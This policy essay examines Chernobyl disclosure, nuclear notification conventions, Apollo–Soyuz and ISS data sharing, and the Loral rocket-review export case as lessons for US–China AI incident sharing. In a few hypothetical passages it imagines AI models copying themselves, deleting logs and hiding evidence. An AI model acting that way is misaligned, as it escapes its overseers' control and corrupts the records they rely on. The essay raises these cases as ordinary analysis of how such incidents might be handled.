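Valery Legasov, of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, led a delegation of 28 to a review meeting at the IAEA in Vienna from 25 to 29 August 1986. About 500 experts from more than 50 countries attended, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won't Scrap Atomic Energy Plans*. The delegation brought a long technical report, *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy, 1986), which described the reactor's design, the events of the night almost minute by minute, the release of radioactive material and the effort to contain it.

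The Soviet experts listed the void coefficient among the design's shortcomings and admitted that the designers had not protected the reactor against this combination of events because they had thought it impossible. The IAEA's advisers called the presentation "frank and open" in their *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986) and wrote that most participants felt the meeting had exceeded their expectations.

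But the delegation put most of the blame on the operators. Its report listed six dangerous violations by the staff and named "an extremely improbable combination" of broken rules as the prime cause. It did not explain that the emergency rods could speed up the reaction. The only hint came in a chapter on repairs, which stated that the rods in other RBMKs would now start 1.2 metres inside the reactor. This would prevent the reaction from growing in the lower part as the rods came down.

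Soviet leaders already knew about the flaw. On 3 July, more than seven weeks before the Vienna meeting, Boris Shcherbina, the head of the government's inquiry, had told them that the rods could make the void effect worse as they entered the reactor. He had also said his experts feared that other countries would "ostracize" the RBMK after an international inspection. About 40% of Soviet nuclear stations used this type, so the government had a strong reason to protect the reactor's reputation.

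Some at the same session argued for honesty. The energy minister, Anatoly Mayorets, pointed out that foreigners had already modelled the accident, and asked whether Moscow should now "present lies to the IAEA". Gorbachev said that nothing should stay secret unless it was specifically military. The published notes do not record who decided to leave the rods out of the Vienna account, or any military reason for doing so.

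The omission lasted about a year. After the meeting, foreign analysts used the Soviet figures for rod positions and power levels to reconstruct the accident. Some found that steam alone could not easily explain such a fast surge and suggested the rods as another cause. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect at another Vienna conference in 1987. They had withheld the explanation but released enough data for others to find it, which a summary alone would not have allowed.

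### How the verdict changed

The IAEA's advisers wrote their first report in a week, mainly from Soviet evidence, and warned that some of it would probably prove wrong. By 1992 they had two new Soviet investigations and much more analysis. The table compares some of their conclusions.

| Question | 1986 report | 1992 report |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Operators broke basic rules while the reactor was in an unstable state | The reactor's physics and rod design, combined with operators' actions and weak regulation |
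| Running below 700 megawatts | Against the rules | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| Switching off emergency cooling | Against the rules | Allowed with the chief engineer's approval, which the staff had |
| Blocking an automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | That shutdown would have saved the reactor | Procedures required the block, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
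| Leaving too few rods in the reactor | Against the rules | Against the rules, but the operators did not know why it was so dangerous |

In the later report, the advisers still thought the operators had acted very unwisely, above all by changing the test on the spot when the reactor was in a very different state from the one they had planned for. But the advisers also criticised the designers for leaving a known flaw in place for years, and wrote that their first report would have been different if the Soviet delegation had described the rods.

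One American had already cited the first verdict in a letter to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, opposing proposed changes to reactor rules on the grounds that the Vienna meeting had blamed human error, not graphite. The changes may have been unnecessary anyway, but a partial account had become an argument against precautions in another country. A laboratory could mislead its rivals in the same way if it blamed an AI accident on careless staff and left out a flaw in its training method.

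### Two conventions in five months

Governments adopted two conventions on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion. One requires countries to notify others of nuclear accidents, and the other makes it easier to send help. The IAEA had drafts by the August meeting, according to an attendee's account, *IAEA Post Accident Review Meeting*. Negotiators could work quickly partly because the agency had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects before the accident. In May, the leaders of seven industrial countries had called for expanding the guidelines on sharing information, according to the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019).

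The first convention requires a country to immediately notify the countries at risk, directly or through the IAEA, when an accident releases or is likely to release radioactive material that may cross a border in amounts that could matter for another country's safety. The convention came into force on 27 October 1986 and now has 136 parties, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. The United States and China are both parties.

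The country where the accident happened must report mostly what a neighbour needs to protect people: the time and place of the accident, the type of facility, what has escaped and how much, the weather, radiation measurements, and the protective steps taken outside the site. It must also give the known or suspected cause, but only as far as it bears on the release. An honest notice about Chernobyl could therefore have met the requirement without describing the control rods in detail. It would have given neighbours the urgent facts, but other RBMK operators would still have needed a full investigation.

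The duty to report accidents under the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", including military reactors such as those on submarines. It does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, but a separate article lets countries report them voluntarily, and the five recognised nuclear powers said they would. This compromise let Washington and Moscow join without a binding duty to disclose where a weapons accident had happened.

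The duty to report is weakened because the country where an accident happens judges whether the danger abroad is serious enough to report. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals and thought the Mayak nuclear complex was the most likely source, but Russia denied any accident there. The levels outside Russia were too low to harm health, so Russia might have had no duty to report the release even if it had come from Mayak.

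The second convention lets a country ask for experts, equipment or medical treatment, but does not require anyone to provide them. The country that receives help directs the work on its own territory. Both sides must protect any confidential information they learn and use it only for the assistance. This confidentiality clause would be useful in an AI agreement, though it relies on trust.

### Peer review, incident reports and a public scale

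The companies and state bodies that ran nuclear stations went further than their governments. On 15 May 1989, operators from 31 countries met in Moscow to sign the charter of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Experts Unite to Prevent Future Accidents* (1989) reports that they planned a shared database and direct contacts between power-station staff. Hansard's *HC Deb 07 June 1989 vol 154 c156W* (1989) records a British minister telling Parliament that WANO was independent of government and that no British official had attended the launch.

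WANO's most important tool is peer review. Experienced staff from other operators spend a few weeks at a station, watching people work, interviewing them and comparing what they see with good practice elsewhere. The team then gives the operator a confidential report on what needs to improve. By 2003 WANO had reached its 200th review, at the South Ukraine station, according to WANO (2003).

Confidentiality encourages managers to show reviewers their problems, since a bad report will not appear in the newspapers. But it also prevents the public from knowing whether the operator has acted on the advice. WANO reviews did not prevent the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where the sea wall was far too low. The reviews had focused on how people ran stations and much less on design. WANO later added emergency planning and some design questions to its reviews.

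WANO's founders competed with one another less than the association's *Safety is everyone's business* suggests when it credits them with setting aside "their competitive and regional differences". A utility in Ukraine does not sell electricity in Georgia or Japan, and reactor builders were not the main members. The operators also shared a commercial interest, because an accident anywhere could turn voters against nuclear power everywhere.

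Regulators exchange detailed reports through a system that the IAEA set up in 1983 and now runs with the Nuclear Energy Agency. Each country chooses which events to report and describes their causes and lessons so that others can check their own plants. Only participating countries can read the reports. The system already existed when the Chernobyl reactor exploded, so its usefulness depended on what governments were willing to report.

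The two agencies also introduced a public scale for nuclear events in 1990. It runs from 0, for events with no safety significance, to 7, for major accidents such as Chernobyl. The rating lets people compare accidents without understanding reactor physics, and it doesn't reveal how to build a reactor. But each country rates its own events, and early ratings can be badly wrong. Japan first gave Fukushima a provisional 4 and raised it to 7 a month later.

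### Cooperation between American and Soviet regulators

The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged information on reactor safety during much of the Cold War, but stopped after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in 1979. Talks resumed after Reagan and Gorbachev met in 1985, and Chernobyl made them more urgent. *Melting Ice with the Peaceful Atom*, by NRC historian Thomas Wellock, describes reluctance on both sides. When an American team visited two undamaged reactors at Chernobyl in March 1987, its Soviet hosts were not eager to discuss formal cooperation and agreed only to talk again.

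In Washington, some military representatives strongly opposed the plan. Carol Kessler, who worked for the NRC and the State Department, recalled an officer standing on a chair at a meeting and telling the others they were ruining their grandchildren's lives. This was close to the objection people now make to an AI agency, although Kessler did not say what the officer thought Moscow would gain.

The work went ahead despite the objections. Reagan and Gorbachev called for an agreement in December 1987, and officials signed one on 26 April 1988, the second anniversary of the accident. The agreement created ten working groups on subjects such as regulation, operations and radiation protection. In 1989, American officials gave first priority to making existing stations safer to operate, according to a letter in the NRC's files. The NRC's *Record of the Third Meeting of the U.S.-USSR Joint Coordinating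 Committee* (1990) shows that the two sides had also arranged joint research on severe accidents by October 1990.

Researchers at Moscow's Kurchatov Institute called this work mutually beneficial in *Joint severe accident studies under US-USSR JCCCNRS*, as participants in joint projects usually do. A later memorandum, held by the U.S. Department of Energy, continued the projects and included a request for reciprocal access to facilities, information and staff. Equal access is much easier to check than equal value from the exchange, because an inspector can count visits.

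The United States also learned useful lessons about its own weapons complex. Its N Reactor in Washington State, which made plutonium and electricity, used graphite and water like the RBMK, although their designs differed in important ways. The Energy Department reviewed the reactor after Chernobyl, shut it down for safety improvements in January 1987 and never restarted it.

### Where rivalry slowed the work

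Fear of exposure did more harm than fear of helping a rival. It kept the rod flaw out of the Vienna account and probably made Soviet officials slow to accept formal cooperation. Their fear that the United States would use safety disclosures against them had some basis. In a memo, Jack Matlock of the US National Security Council called Moscow's handling of Chernobyl a "PR fiasco" and saw indirect ways to take advantage of it, though he warned against pushing too hard.

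Until 1994, the United States and its allies restricted sales of computers and control equipment to the Soviet bloc through a committee called COCOM. Such equipment could have made Soviet reactors safer. Legasov told the July 1986 meeting that a recent international assessment had ranked Finland's Loviisa station, which combined Soviet reactors with Western automation, as the best in the world. At Chernobyl, the computer that calculated how many rods were effectively in the reactor took 10 to 15 minutes and stood about 50 metres from the operators' desk.

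But the most urgent repairs needed no Western computers. Soon after the accident, Soviet engineers began to keep the rods further inside the reactor, add fixed absorbers and use slightly richer fuel. They could also have put the rod reading where the operators would see it. Export limits may have delayed better control systems, but they do not explain why the designers left a known flaw in the rods uncorrected for three years.

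The largest Western aid programmes came only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In July 1992, G7 leaders agreed on a plan to improve Soviet-designed reactors, and donors created a special fund the next year. They attached conditions to some grants, including promises to close older reactors. These programmes are weak evidence about cooperation between rivals, because by then Russia, Ukraine and Lithuania were countries the West hoped to befriend.

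Even then, concerns about legal liability caused delays, though military objections did not. American suppliers worried that they would have to pay if a reactor they had worked on later had an accident, and most would not start without government insurance. The Moscow Times' *Westinghouse to Take on Reactor Risk* reported that Westinghouse was an exception and agreed to install equipment such as fire doors and cooling valves without it. Western firms also competed for the contracts, and people in the receiving countries complained that consultants took too much of the money. An American AI company asked to repair a Chinese model would probably worry about liability too.

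### How far the comparison with AI holds

By 1986, a safer power station gave neither superpower much military advantage. Both had thousands of warheads and other ways to make plutonium, so American advice on training control-room staff would not have strengthened the Soviet arsenal. This points to a low k in Grieco's formula, because Moscow could not easily turn the gain into power over the United States. AI knowledge has far more military uses. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can improve a tool for cyberattacks as well as a medical assistant.

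The nuclear case therefore offers little support for sharing training methods, but better support for comparing how people run dangerous systems. A visiting team at an AI laboratory could watch a drill in which staff had to stop a model that was copying itself, and ask the night shift who had authority to shut it down. The visitors would not need to see the model's weights or training code, and the laboratory could run the drill on an old model so that the visitors learned nothing about its newest one.

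Western utilities did not own RBMKs, so most of them could not use the details of the control rod flaw. American and Chinese laboratories build their models in broadly similar ways, so a flaw in one country's models is more likely to exist in the other's. This makes AI warnings more useful to the country receiving them, but also more sensitive, because a rival can more easily use whatever else the warning reveals.

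Moscow also had less choice about admitting its accident than a government would have after an AI accident, because radiation detectors in Sweden picked up the fallout within two days. No such detectors exist for AI accidents, so the US–China incident channel would depend more on a government's willingness to report than the nuclear convention does.

Governments turned the IAEA's voluntary guidelines into treaties only after Chernobyl, but the earlier drafting saved them time. American and Chinese officials could prepare in the same way by agreeing now on the wording of an incident notice and a severity scale, even if neither government is yet willing to make reporting compulsory.

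## Technology-transfer objections to Apollo–Soyuz and the space station

For the Apollo–Soyuz flight of July 1975, American and Soviet engineers had to join two spacecraft in orbit with five people aboard, so each side needed exact information about the other's hardware. Nuclear experts from rival countries, by contrast, could share information without connecting their reactors. Critics in Washington objected that the Soviet Union would acquire American technology through the flight and that Soviet spacecraft were unsafe. When Russia joined the space station programme in 1993, Americans worried more about Russian missile exports and about depending on a partner that might not meet its commitments.

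### What each side had to tell the other

*The Partnership* (Ezell and Ezell, 1978), NASA's official history of Apollo–Soyuz, covers the preparations in detail but mostly from the American side, because Soviet officials declined to discuss history with the Ezells. American and Soviet engineers had to exchange information on docking, cabin air, communications and safety.

Apollo crews breathed pure oxygen at about a third of normal air pressure, while Soyuz crews breathed ordinary air at normal pressure. A cosmonaut who moved straight into Apollo could have got the bends, in which nitrogen forms bubbles in the blood. NASA therefore built a docking module to serve as an airlock, and the Soviet side agreed to lower the pressure in Soyuz and raise the share of oxygen. On Soyuz 16, a rehearsal in December 1974, the crew lowered the pressure to 540 millimetres of mercury and then 510, compared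 with 760 at sea level. Soviet engineers also had to show that the clothes and cameras the cosmonauts took into Apollo would not burn easily.

Soyuz carried an American radio, and the two sides agreed that American specialists would help check it at the Soviet launch site. The control centres also exchanged tracking data and visiting specialists. Moscow offered to give NASA the launch date of Soyuz 16 five days ahead if NASA kept it from the press. Glynn Lunney, the American technical director, replied that NASA would rather not know, because it could not hide its own part in a joint exercise from reporters. Similarly, an American laboratory with a legal duty to report incidents might have to turn down a confidential Chinese warning because it could not promise to keep it secret.

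### How the docking mechanism kept designs private

The docking mechanism is the clearest example of interface-only exchange, in which two sides share only what their systems need to work together, not how they designed or built them. Earlier spacecraft had docked by pushing a probe on one craft into a socket on the other. Both teams now wanted a mechanism that let either craft take the active role, which would also make rescues easier. NASA engineer Caldwell Johnson had proposed such a mechanism in 1963, according to a NASA chronology.

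Each spacecraft carried a ring with blunt, finger-like guides. When the rings met, the guides slid between one another and lined up the two craft. Capture latches then engaged, and shock absorbers on the active craft damped the remaining motion. A winch pulled the ring back until stronger latches could lock the craft together.

In November 1971 the Americans brought to Moscow a design with four guides and hydraulic shock absorbers. The Soviet designer, Vladimir Syromyatnikov, proposed three guides and electromechanical absorbers. *The Partnership* explains that each number of guides suited its type of absorber. A hydraulic absorber would most likely fail by leaking and collapsing, so the Americans wanted eight to limit the effect of losing one. Electromechanical absorbers would most likely jam in pairs, so the Soviet team wanted fewer.

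The engineers agreed on three guides, largely because the Soviet team had already invested more in its design. Each side could build its own kind of shock absorbers, provided they could handle the force of docking. The capture latches followed an American design, and the stronger latches followed a Soviet one. By April 1972 the shared design fitted on four sheets of drawings, which gave the dimensions of the parts that had to meet, and *The Partnership* reports that five later updates made only minor changes. Engineers from both countries then tested the mechanisms together, starting with a two-fifths-scale model.

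The engineers had to reveal more than the four sheets suggest. The Soviet side had to disclose that the mechanism could be no wider than 1.3 metres, because anything larger would not fit under the cover on their rocket. Johnson thought letters and occasional meetings would be too slow, and wanted very frequent meetings between designers with the authority to make decisions. He also expected each side to need a vast number of drawings and performance analyses to understand the system it was connecting to. Exchanging only interface information limited what the engineers handed over, but it still required them to spend a lot of time together. The most serious complaints about leaks concerned what Soviet visitors could learn by watching Americans work.

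### The objections in Washington

*Aviation Week* reported in January 1974, after talking to some American astronauts, that Soyuz was in some ways less capable than the Mercury capsule Americans had flown almost 13 years earlier. *The Partnership* calls the comparison unfair because Soviet designers built Soyuz to fly mainly under automatic control, with the crew monitoring more than piloting.

William Proxmire, a Democratic senator who chaired the subcommittee in charge of NASA's budget, was the most persistent critic. He demanded a full safety review in September 1974, after Soyuz 15 failed to dock with a Soviet space station. On 14 July 1975, the day before launch, he issued a list of objections that cited CIA data. In it he said that the Soyuz docking system had failed almost half the time, that there had been "some technology flow to the Soviet Union", and that Moscow had gained most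 from observing American management and operations.

The CIA was less concerned about technology. Carl Duckett, its deputy director for science and technology, had briefed Proxmire's subcommittee on 4 June. According to the CIA's *DCI Briefing of the Subcommittee on Housing and Urban Development* (1975), he called the Soviet advantages "fairly minimal", since much of the information on Apollo was already public. He said the main advantage would be exposure to more efficient American training. He expected the United States to gain politically, but to get very few technical benefits. Proxmire still opposed the flight because he thought the United States would gain little and the Soviets would gain more.

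Duckett did support one of Proxmire's safety concerns. Two other cosmonauts were already aboard a Soviet space station, and he doubted that Soviet controllers could handle two missions at once. NASA replied that Moscow would use separate control centres and teams. NASA also calculated that the two missions would share a Soviet ground station only twice, for about 30 seconds and 90 seconds, according to *The Partnership*.

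The joint flight went almost perfectly. The worst danger came from the American craft, when toxic fumes entered Apollo's cabin during its descent, several days after it separated from Soyuz.

### What Moscow disclosed about its failures

NASA could not judge Soyuz without knowing why earlier flights had gone wrong. Three cosmonauts had died on Soyuz 11 in June 1971, and for two years the Americans had only confused hints about the cause, some pointing to a valve and others to the seals on a hatch. In October 1973 Konstantin Bushuyev, Lunney's Soviet counterpart, gave them a detailed account.

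Twelve small explosive charges should have fired in sequence to separate two parts of the spacecraft, but they fired all at once. The shock opened a valve at a height of 168 kilometres, and the loss of air killed the crew within about 30 seconds. The Soviets also supplied flight data, which NASA's engineers found agreed with this explanation. *The Partnership* adds that Bushuyev apparently had to persuade many people at home that the Americans needed the details.

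Moscow explained the next failure faster. On 5 April 1975 a relay failed during a Soyuz launch, and the rocket strayed off course. The escape system brought the two cosmonauts down alive, but subjected them to nearly 14 times normal gravity. In May, Bushuyev told NASA that the rockets for the joint flight used a different relay and changed circuits, and that this version had already flown ten times. NASA sent Proxmire a summary on 4 June, according to *The Partnership*.

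Soviet officials were much less honest about failures that did not affect the joint flight. At the meeting where Bushuyev explained Soyuz 11, a more senior official, Boris Petrov, told NASA that nobody had planned to send a crew to the Salyut 2 station and that another craft, Cosmos 557, had nothing to do with human spaceflight. Later Russian accounts showed that both were stations meant for crews and had failed before anyone could board.

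NASA's safety panel had no first-hand data on Soyuz and relied on the judgement of engineers who had worked with the Soviet team. *The Partnership* recounts that when the panel met Bushuyev in February 1975, an interpreter first had to assure him that the panel had no connection with American intelligence, because Russian uses one word, *bezopasnost'*, for both safety and security. The Chinese word *anquan* also has both meanings, so an AI safety agency would have to explain its purpose just as carefully.

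### Whether technology leaked in 1975

Christopher Kraft, who directed the NASA centre that led the project, called the charge of a technological giveaway unfounded. He wrote in his foreword to the Ezells' history that nobody could build an Apollo by reading a book or visiting a factory, because it took years of small steps and a large trained workforce. He accepted that both sides had gained some new knowledge. Kraft was defending his own programme, but Duckett, who was not, reached a similar conclusion. Neither Proxmire's list nor the CIA memo identifies a particular American secret that reached a Soviet spacecraft or missile.

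The Soviet government was at least as worried about its own secrets, since the organisations that built Soyuz also worked on missiles. Declassified papers described in The Space Review's *Handshakes and histories* show that the government created a separate control centre for the flight inside a secret institute, so that the Americans would not see the institute's military work. It also listed the staff who could meet Americans and took them off military projects while the joint project lasted. The KGB supervised the arrangements. After the flight, a Soyuz mock-up went on display in a Washington museum, and American intelligence officers came one evening to measure it.

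Some of the technology later went to the United States. The Space Review describes how Syromyatnikov's team developed the 1975 docking system further. In the 1990s, NASA bought Russian docking mechanisms for the space shuttle.

In *U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* (1985), the congressional Office of Technology Assessment considered technology transfer a serious concern for any future project. It accepted that Moscow was trying hard to acquire Western space technology, but warned that very strict controls could also cut Americans off from good Soviet research. It thought the main difficulty would be determining what was militarily sensitive and who had the authority to decide, which is also the difficulty with sharing AI safety research.

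Apollo–Soyuz is an encouraging precedent, but sharing information was easier there than it would be with AI. NASA had already published much of the information on the Apollo spacecraft, which was making its last flight. American AI companies are still improving their best models and keep most of their training methods private.

### Russia joins the space station

By 1993 the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Washington worried that underpaid Russian engineers would sell missile technology abroad. India had agreed in 1991 to buy Russian rocket engines that burn liquid hydrogen, and the technology to make them. In 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on the Russian seller and the Indian space agency, arguing that the sale broke the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among governments to limit exports of missile technology. The charge was debatable because these engines need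 very cold fuel, which makes them poorly suited to missiles.

In the summer of 1993 Russia agreed to sell India the engines without the manufacturing technology. On 2 September Vice-President Al Gore and Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin signed a statement on building a space station together, and Russia committed to following the missile export rules. NASA also agreed to pay Russia $400 million over four years, mostly for joint work on the Russian station Mir. Washington was using space cooperation to stop technology from reaching other countries, almost the reverse of Proxmire's worry. The bargain delayed India's acquisition of the technology but did not prevent it, and India successfully flew its own hydrogen engine in 2014.

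Many in Congress now feared becoming dependent on Russia. They wanted Russia to improve the station without becoming essential to it, but the design relied on Russia for two of the first modules. A Russian company built Zarya with American money, and it reached orbit in November 1998. Russia was supposed to pay for Zvezda, which provided living quarters and engines, but the Russian government repeatedly failed to fund it. Zvezda arrived in July 2000, more than two years late. During the delay, NASA started work on a substitute for Zvezda's engines and paid Russia another $60 million to keep work on the module going, though the payment was officially for research time on the station.

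American officials also concluded that some Russian companies and institutes were still helping Iran's missile programme. The Iran Nonproliferation Act of 2000 therefore barred NASA from making extra payments to the Russian space agency for the station. The president could lift the ban by certifying that Russia was working to stop the spread of weapons technology to Iran, and that neither the agency nor any organisation under its control had supplied such technology in the past year. The act also made narrow exceptions, including one for saving the lives of people on the station.

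Congress set the condition aside when NASA needed Russian help. Russia's obligation to provide free seats and lifeboats was due to end in 2006, so in 2005 Congress exempted payments for them until 2012, and later extended the exemption to 2016 and then to 2020. After the last shuttle flight in 2011, American astronauts had no other way to reach the station until SpaceX carried a crew there in 2020. The price of a Soyuz seat rose from about $20 million to about $90 million over those years, and NASA spent roughly $4 billion in all.

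A threat to withhold something works badly when the country making it would suffer as much as its target. The United States could credibly threaten to stop sending China unpublished AI research, because American laboratories would lose little. The threat would be weaker if American banks had come to rely on Chinese warnings.

### The station's rules for sharing data

The 1998 agreement among the station's partners has a detailed clause on technical data, which JAXA's *Article 19 Exchange of Data and Goods* reproduces. Each partner must transfer whatever both sides consider necessary for their work on the station. Partners should normally share information needed for interfaces, integration or safety without special restrictions. The table applies the clause to AI, mostly using the imagined bank test.

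| Kind of data | Rule on the space station | A possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for interfaces, integration or safety | Normally passes without restriction | Format of an incident notice, or a warning that a model deletes logs |
| Detailed design or manufacturing data needed for the same purposes | Passes, but the sender may mark it | The training change that stopped the model from hiding evidence |
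| Export-controlled or commercially valuable | Sender marks it and states the conditions of use | An unpublished way of testing for the problem |
| Classified | Passes only if both sides agree, and the receiver must protect it as well as the sender does | Test questions based on secret knowledge of pathogens |

A typical mark on shared data would limit its use to station work and forbid the receiver to pass it on without the sender's written permission. The receiving government must make its contractors follow the same conditions. These duties continue even if a country leaves the station partnership, which would matter for an AI agency whose members might quarrel.

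An agency could copy most of this clause. The most useful part is the presumption that safety information is shared freely unless the sender has a reason to mark it, since officials would otherwise be tempted to mark everything. But the clause doesn't require any partner to break its own export laws, so American and Chinese officials could still block a transfer. Marking also depends on the receiver's honesty, since it can't stop an engineer from using a remembered training method in their own country.

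The agency could also copy the idea behind the docking drawings. A tester's software has to work with a laboratory's model, though two models do not have to fit together as spacecraft do. The two countries could agree on how testers send tasks, which tools the model may use, and how to record the results. Each laboratory would build its own side of the connection and keep its model private. The results would be less reassuring than those of a docking test, because engineers can measure a latch, but a model that behaves well in every agreed test may still behave badly elsewhere.

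### Cooperation since the invasion of Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 strained the station partnership but did not end it. Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, suggested that the station might fall on the United States or Europe without Russian help. In July 2022, NASA and Roscosmos agreed to exchange seats on each other's spacecraft without payment. Lenta.ru's *НАСА и «Роскосмос» продлили соглашение о перекрестных полетах на МКС* (2026) reported in November that they had extended the agreement. A NASA spokesman said the exchange ensures that the station always has people trained for essential maintenance and spacewalks.

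The agencies also agreed in July 2026 to run the station through 2030, two years longer than Roscosmos had announced a year earlier. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the agencies had discussed common technical standards for the separate stations each country may build next, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026). Common standards would let the two countries keep exchanging only interface information after they stop sharing a station.

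In June 2026, NASA and Roscosmos disagreed about whether an air leak on the International Space Station put the crew in immediate danger. Engineers had first noticed air leaking from a tunnel attached to the Zvezda module in 2019, and the agencies had argued for months about the cause and the repair. On 5 June the leak doubled to about two pounds of air a day. NASA ordered five of the crew into a docked SpaceX capsule for about two hours while Roscosmos prepared to work on the cracks, according to South China Morning Post's *Astronauts take shelter as air leaks worsen on International Space Station* (2026). Roscosmos said there was no immediate threat, and it paused the repair to take more measurements. Billings (2026) reported in *Astronauts take shelter on the International Space Station because of air leaks* that the order may have resulted from a misunderstanding between the two control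 centres.

NASA and Roscosmos shared data but still disagreed about how serious the leak was. NASA could nevertheless protect its astronauts without waiting for Roscosmos to accept its diagnosis. The Apollo–Soyuz planners had similarly arranged for the two craft to separate in an emergency and for each to deal with its own situation. An AI incident agreement should likewise let either government disconnect its own systems at once and discuss the causes later.

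### Dependence and leakage

On the space station, dependence on Russia has caused more visible trouble than leaked technology. It led to the delay over the Zvezda module, the expensive Soyuz seats and Rogozin's threat. Public accounts of the station contain no comparable example of Russia gaining a military advantage from safety data. This is limited evidence that sharing was safe, since a successful leak might stay secret and Russia already had excellent rockets and long experience of space stations. Washington has judged the risk differently for China, and Congress has largely barred NASA from working with it.

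The partnership also lasted because each country depended on the other. Russian engines help keep the station in orbit, and American solar panels supply much of the power used on the Russian side, so neither country could easily leave in 2022. A realist might accept this arrangement because a partner that cheats or leaves also endangers its own crew.

A joint AI agency would not make its members dependent on each other in this way. If China stopped sending reports, American laboratories would keep running their models, and Chinese laboratories would do the same if American reports stopped. The United States could therefore leave quickly after a serious leak, which should reassure realists. But either country could leave just as easily over an unrelated dispute, as the United States did in 1999 when it abandoned the exchanges between nuclear weapons laboratories.

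## How Chinese rocket failure reviews became an export-control case

In the 1990s, American engineers knew a lot about rockets that China did not, whereas they had little to teach Russia when it joined the space station. China lost three rockets carrying American-built satellites between December 1992 and February 1996. Engineers from the satellites' makers, Hughes and Space Systems/Loral, helped find out why because they did not want to lose more satellites. US officials later concluded that the advice could also make Chinese missiles more reliable. Realists have a very similar fear about a joint AI agency.

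The satellites were sent to China for launch because the United States had too little launch capacity and American launches cost two to four times as much, according to *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), the Stanford University critique of the Cox Report. But Chinese satellite rockets were closely related to Chinese missiles. The Long March 2, 3 and 4 rockets all used an intercontinental missile as their booster, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*.

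### The Intelsat 708 crash

At about 3 a.m. on 15 February 1996, a new Long March 3B rocket tipped over before it cleared its launch tower at Xichang, in south-western China. After 22 seconds it hit a hillside, destroying the Loral-built satellite Intelsat 708 and a nearby village. Chinese officials reported six deaths, while other accounts put the number at about 100.

Twelve days later the state launch company, China Great Wall, blamed a broken wire in the guidance system. Insurers had already paid almost $500 million for Chinese launch failures, and they would not cover the next launch until independent experts had reviewed this finding. Great Wall asked Wah Lim, a vice-president of Loral, to chair the review. Lim recruited engineers from Loral, Hughes and the German company Daimler-Benz, along with retired experts from other organisations. They met Chinese engineers in California in late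 April and in Beijing a week later.

The dispute was about the system that measured which way the rocket was pointing. Gyroscopes kept a small platform steady inside a set of movable frames while the rocket turned around it. The guidance system steered by comparing the rocket's direction with the platform's. During its short flight the rocket had veered three times, about seven seconds apart. The Chinese engineers thought a wire to the motor on the inner frame had repeatedly come loose and reconnected. But they had reproduced only the first seven or eight seconds of the flight. They had also dismissed as bad data a sensor reading from another part, the follow-up frame, that stayed flat throughout the flight.

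The reviewers thought a single permanent break, possibly somewhere else, was more plausible. They told the Chinese engineers to explain the flat reading and reproduce the whole flight. Ten days after receiving the reviewers' report, Great Wall began testing the follow-up frame. By late June it had traced the fault to deteriorated connections in an amplifier that powered the frame's motor.

### A fax without a licence

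Loral had licences to export the satellite, but not to investigate a rocket failure. Two licences it received in early 1996 for other satellites explicitly ruled out any discussion of such failures. On 11 April, Stephen Bryen, an outside member of the company's security committee, recommended showing any report to the State Department before China saw it. The others at the meeting agreed, but nobody told Lim.

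Nick Yen, the review's secretary, faxed a draft to Great Wall on 7 May. Loral's general counsel found a copy on her desk two days later and worried that it might need a licence. On 10 May she, the export control manager and the company's president agreed that it should not be sent. Yen faxed the final version to China the same day. The full report ran to about 200 pages.

The government found out because a Pentagon export analyst read about the fax in the trade newspaper *Space News* and called Loral. The State Department then told both companies to stop, and they cancelled a third round of meetings.

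### Why a failure analysis teaches more than the fault

Knowing which amplifier had failed would help China repair one guidance system, used on three of its rockets, but the reviewers' method could help with any rocket or missile. The reviewers insisted on accounting for every reading, including inconvenient ones, and on reproducing the entire failure before accepting an explanation. In 1998 a US interagency team said its greatest technical concern was China's exposure to these Western diagnostic methods.

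Hughes had given similar lessons in structural loads, the forces a rocket has to withstand. Its satellites Optus B2 and Apstar 2 were lost in December 1992 and January 1995 when the fairing, the cover that protects a satellite during the climb, failed on Long March 2E rockets. A large satellite often needs a fairing wider than the rocket's top stage. The House Select Committee's *Nose Fairings on Rockets and Ballistic Missiles* explains that such fairings shake severely as the rocket approaches and passes the speed of sound.

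After the first loss, China added rivets to the cover but did not make the structural changes Hughes had suggested. The new cover survived a launch in August 1994 but later failed in strong winter winds, as the old one had. The Chinese engineers had strengthened the part without properly understanding the forces on it.

To calculate those forces, engineers use coupled loads analysis. They represent the satellite as a grid of points, join it to a model of the rocket, and work out how each affects the other as they shake. According to the Select Committee that wrote the Cox Report, Hughes found the Chinese analysis deficient and sent engineers to Beijing to work on it with Chinese engineers. China then strengthened the cover, improved its analysis and set stricter wind limits for launches. Unlike the stronger cover, the improved analysis could also apply to a missile of a completely different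 shape.

The basic technique was not secret. NASA's guide *Flight Loads Analysis as a Spacecraft Design Tool* (Goddard Space Flight Center, 1996) recommended it the same month that Loral's reviewers first met. A Chinese rebuttal to the Cox Committee, reproduced by FAS (1999), argued that the simplified satellite model used in the calculation cannot reveal the satellite's real structure. This is a good defence of sharing the model, which resembles the docking drawings for Apollo–Soyuz, but it does not answer the American complaint that Chinese engineers had learned to analyse their own rockets better.

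### Whether the advice helped Chinese missiles

American agencies disagreed about how much harm the Loral review had done.

| Who assessed it | When | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | June 1996 | The report disclosed no significant missile technology |
| Defense Department | August 1996 | The reviewers very likely led China to the true fault, with potential for moderate harm |
| State Department | March 1997 | The information could significantly improve the guidance system's reliability |
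| Defense Department's technology security office | May 1997 | Chinese rockets and missiles were likely to become more reliable |
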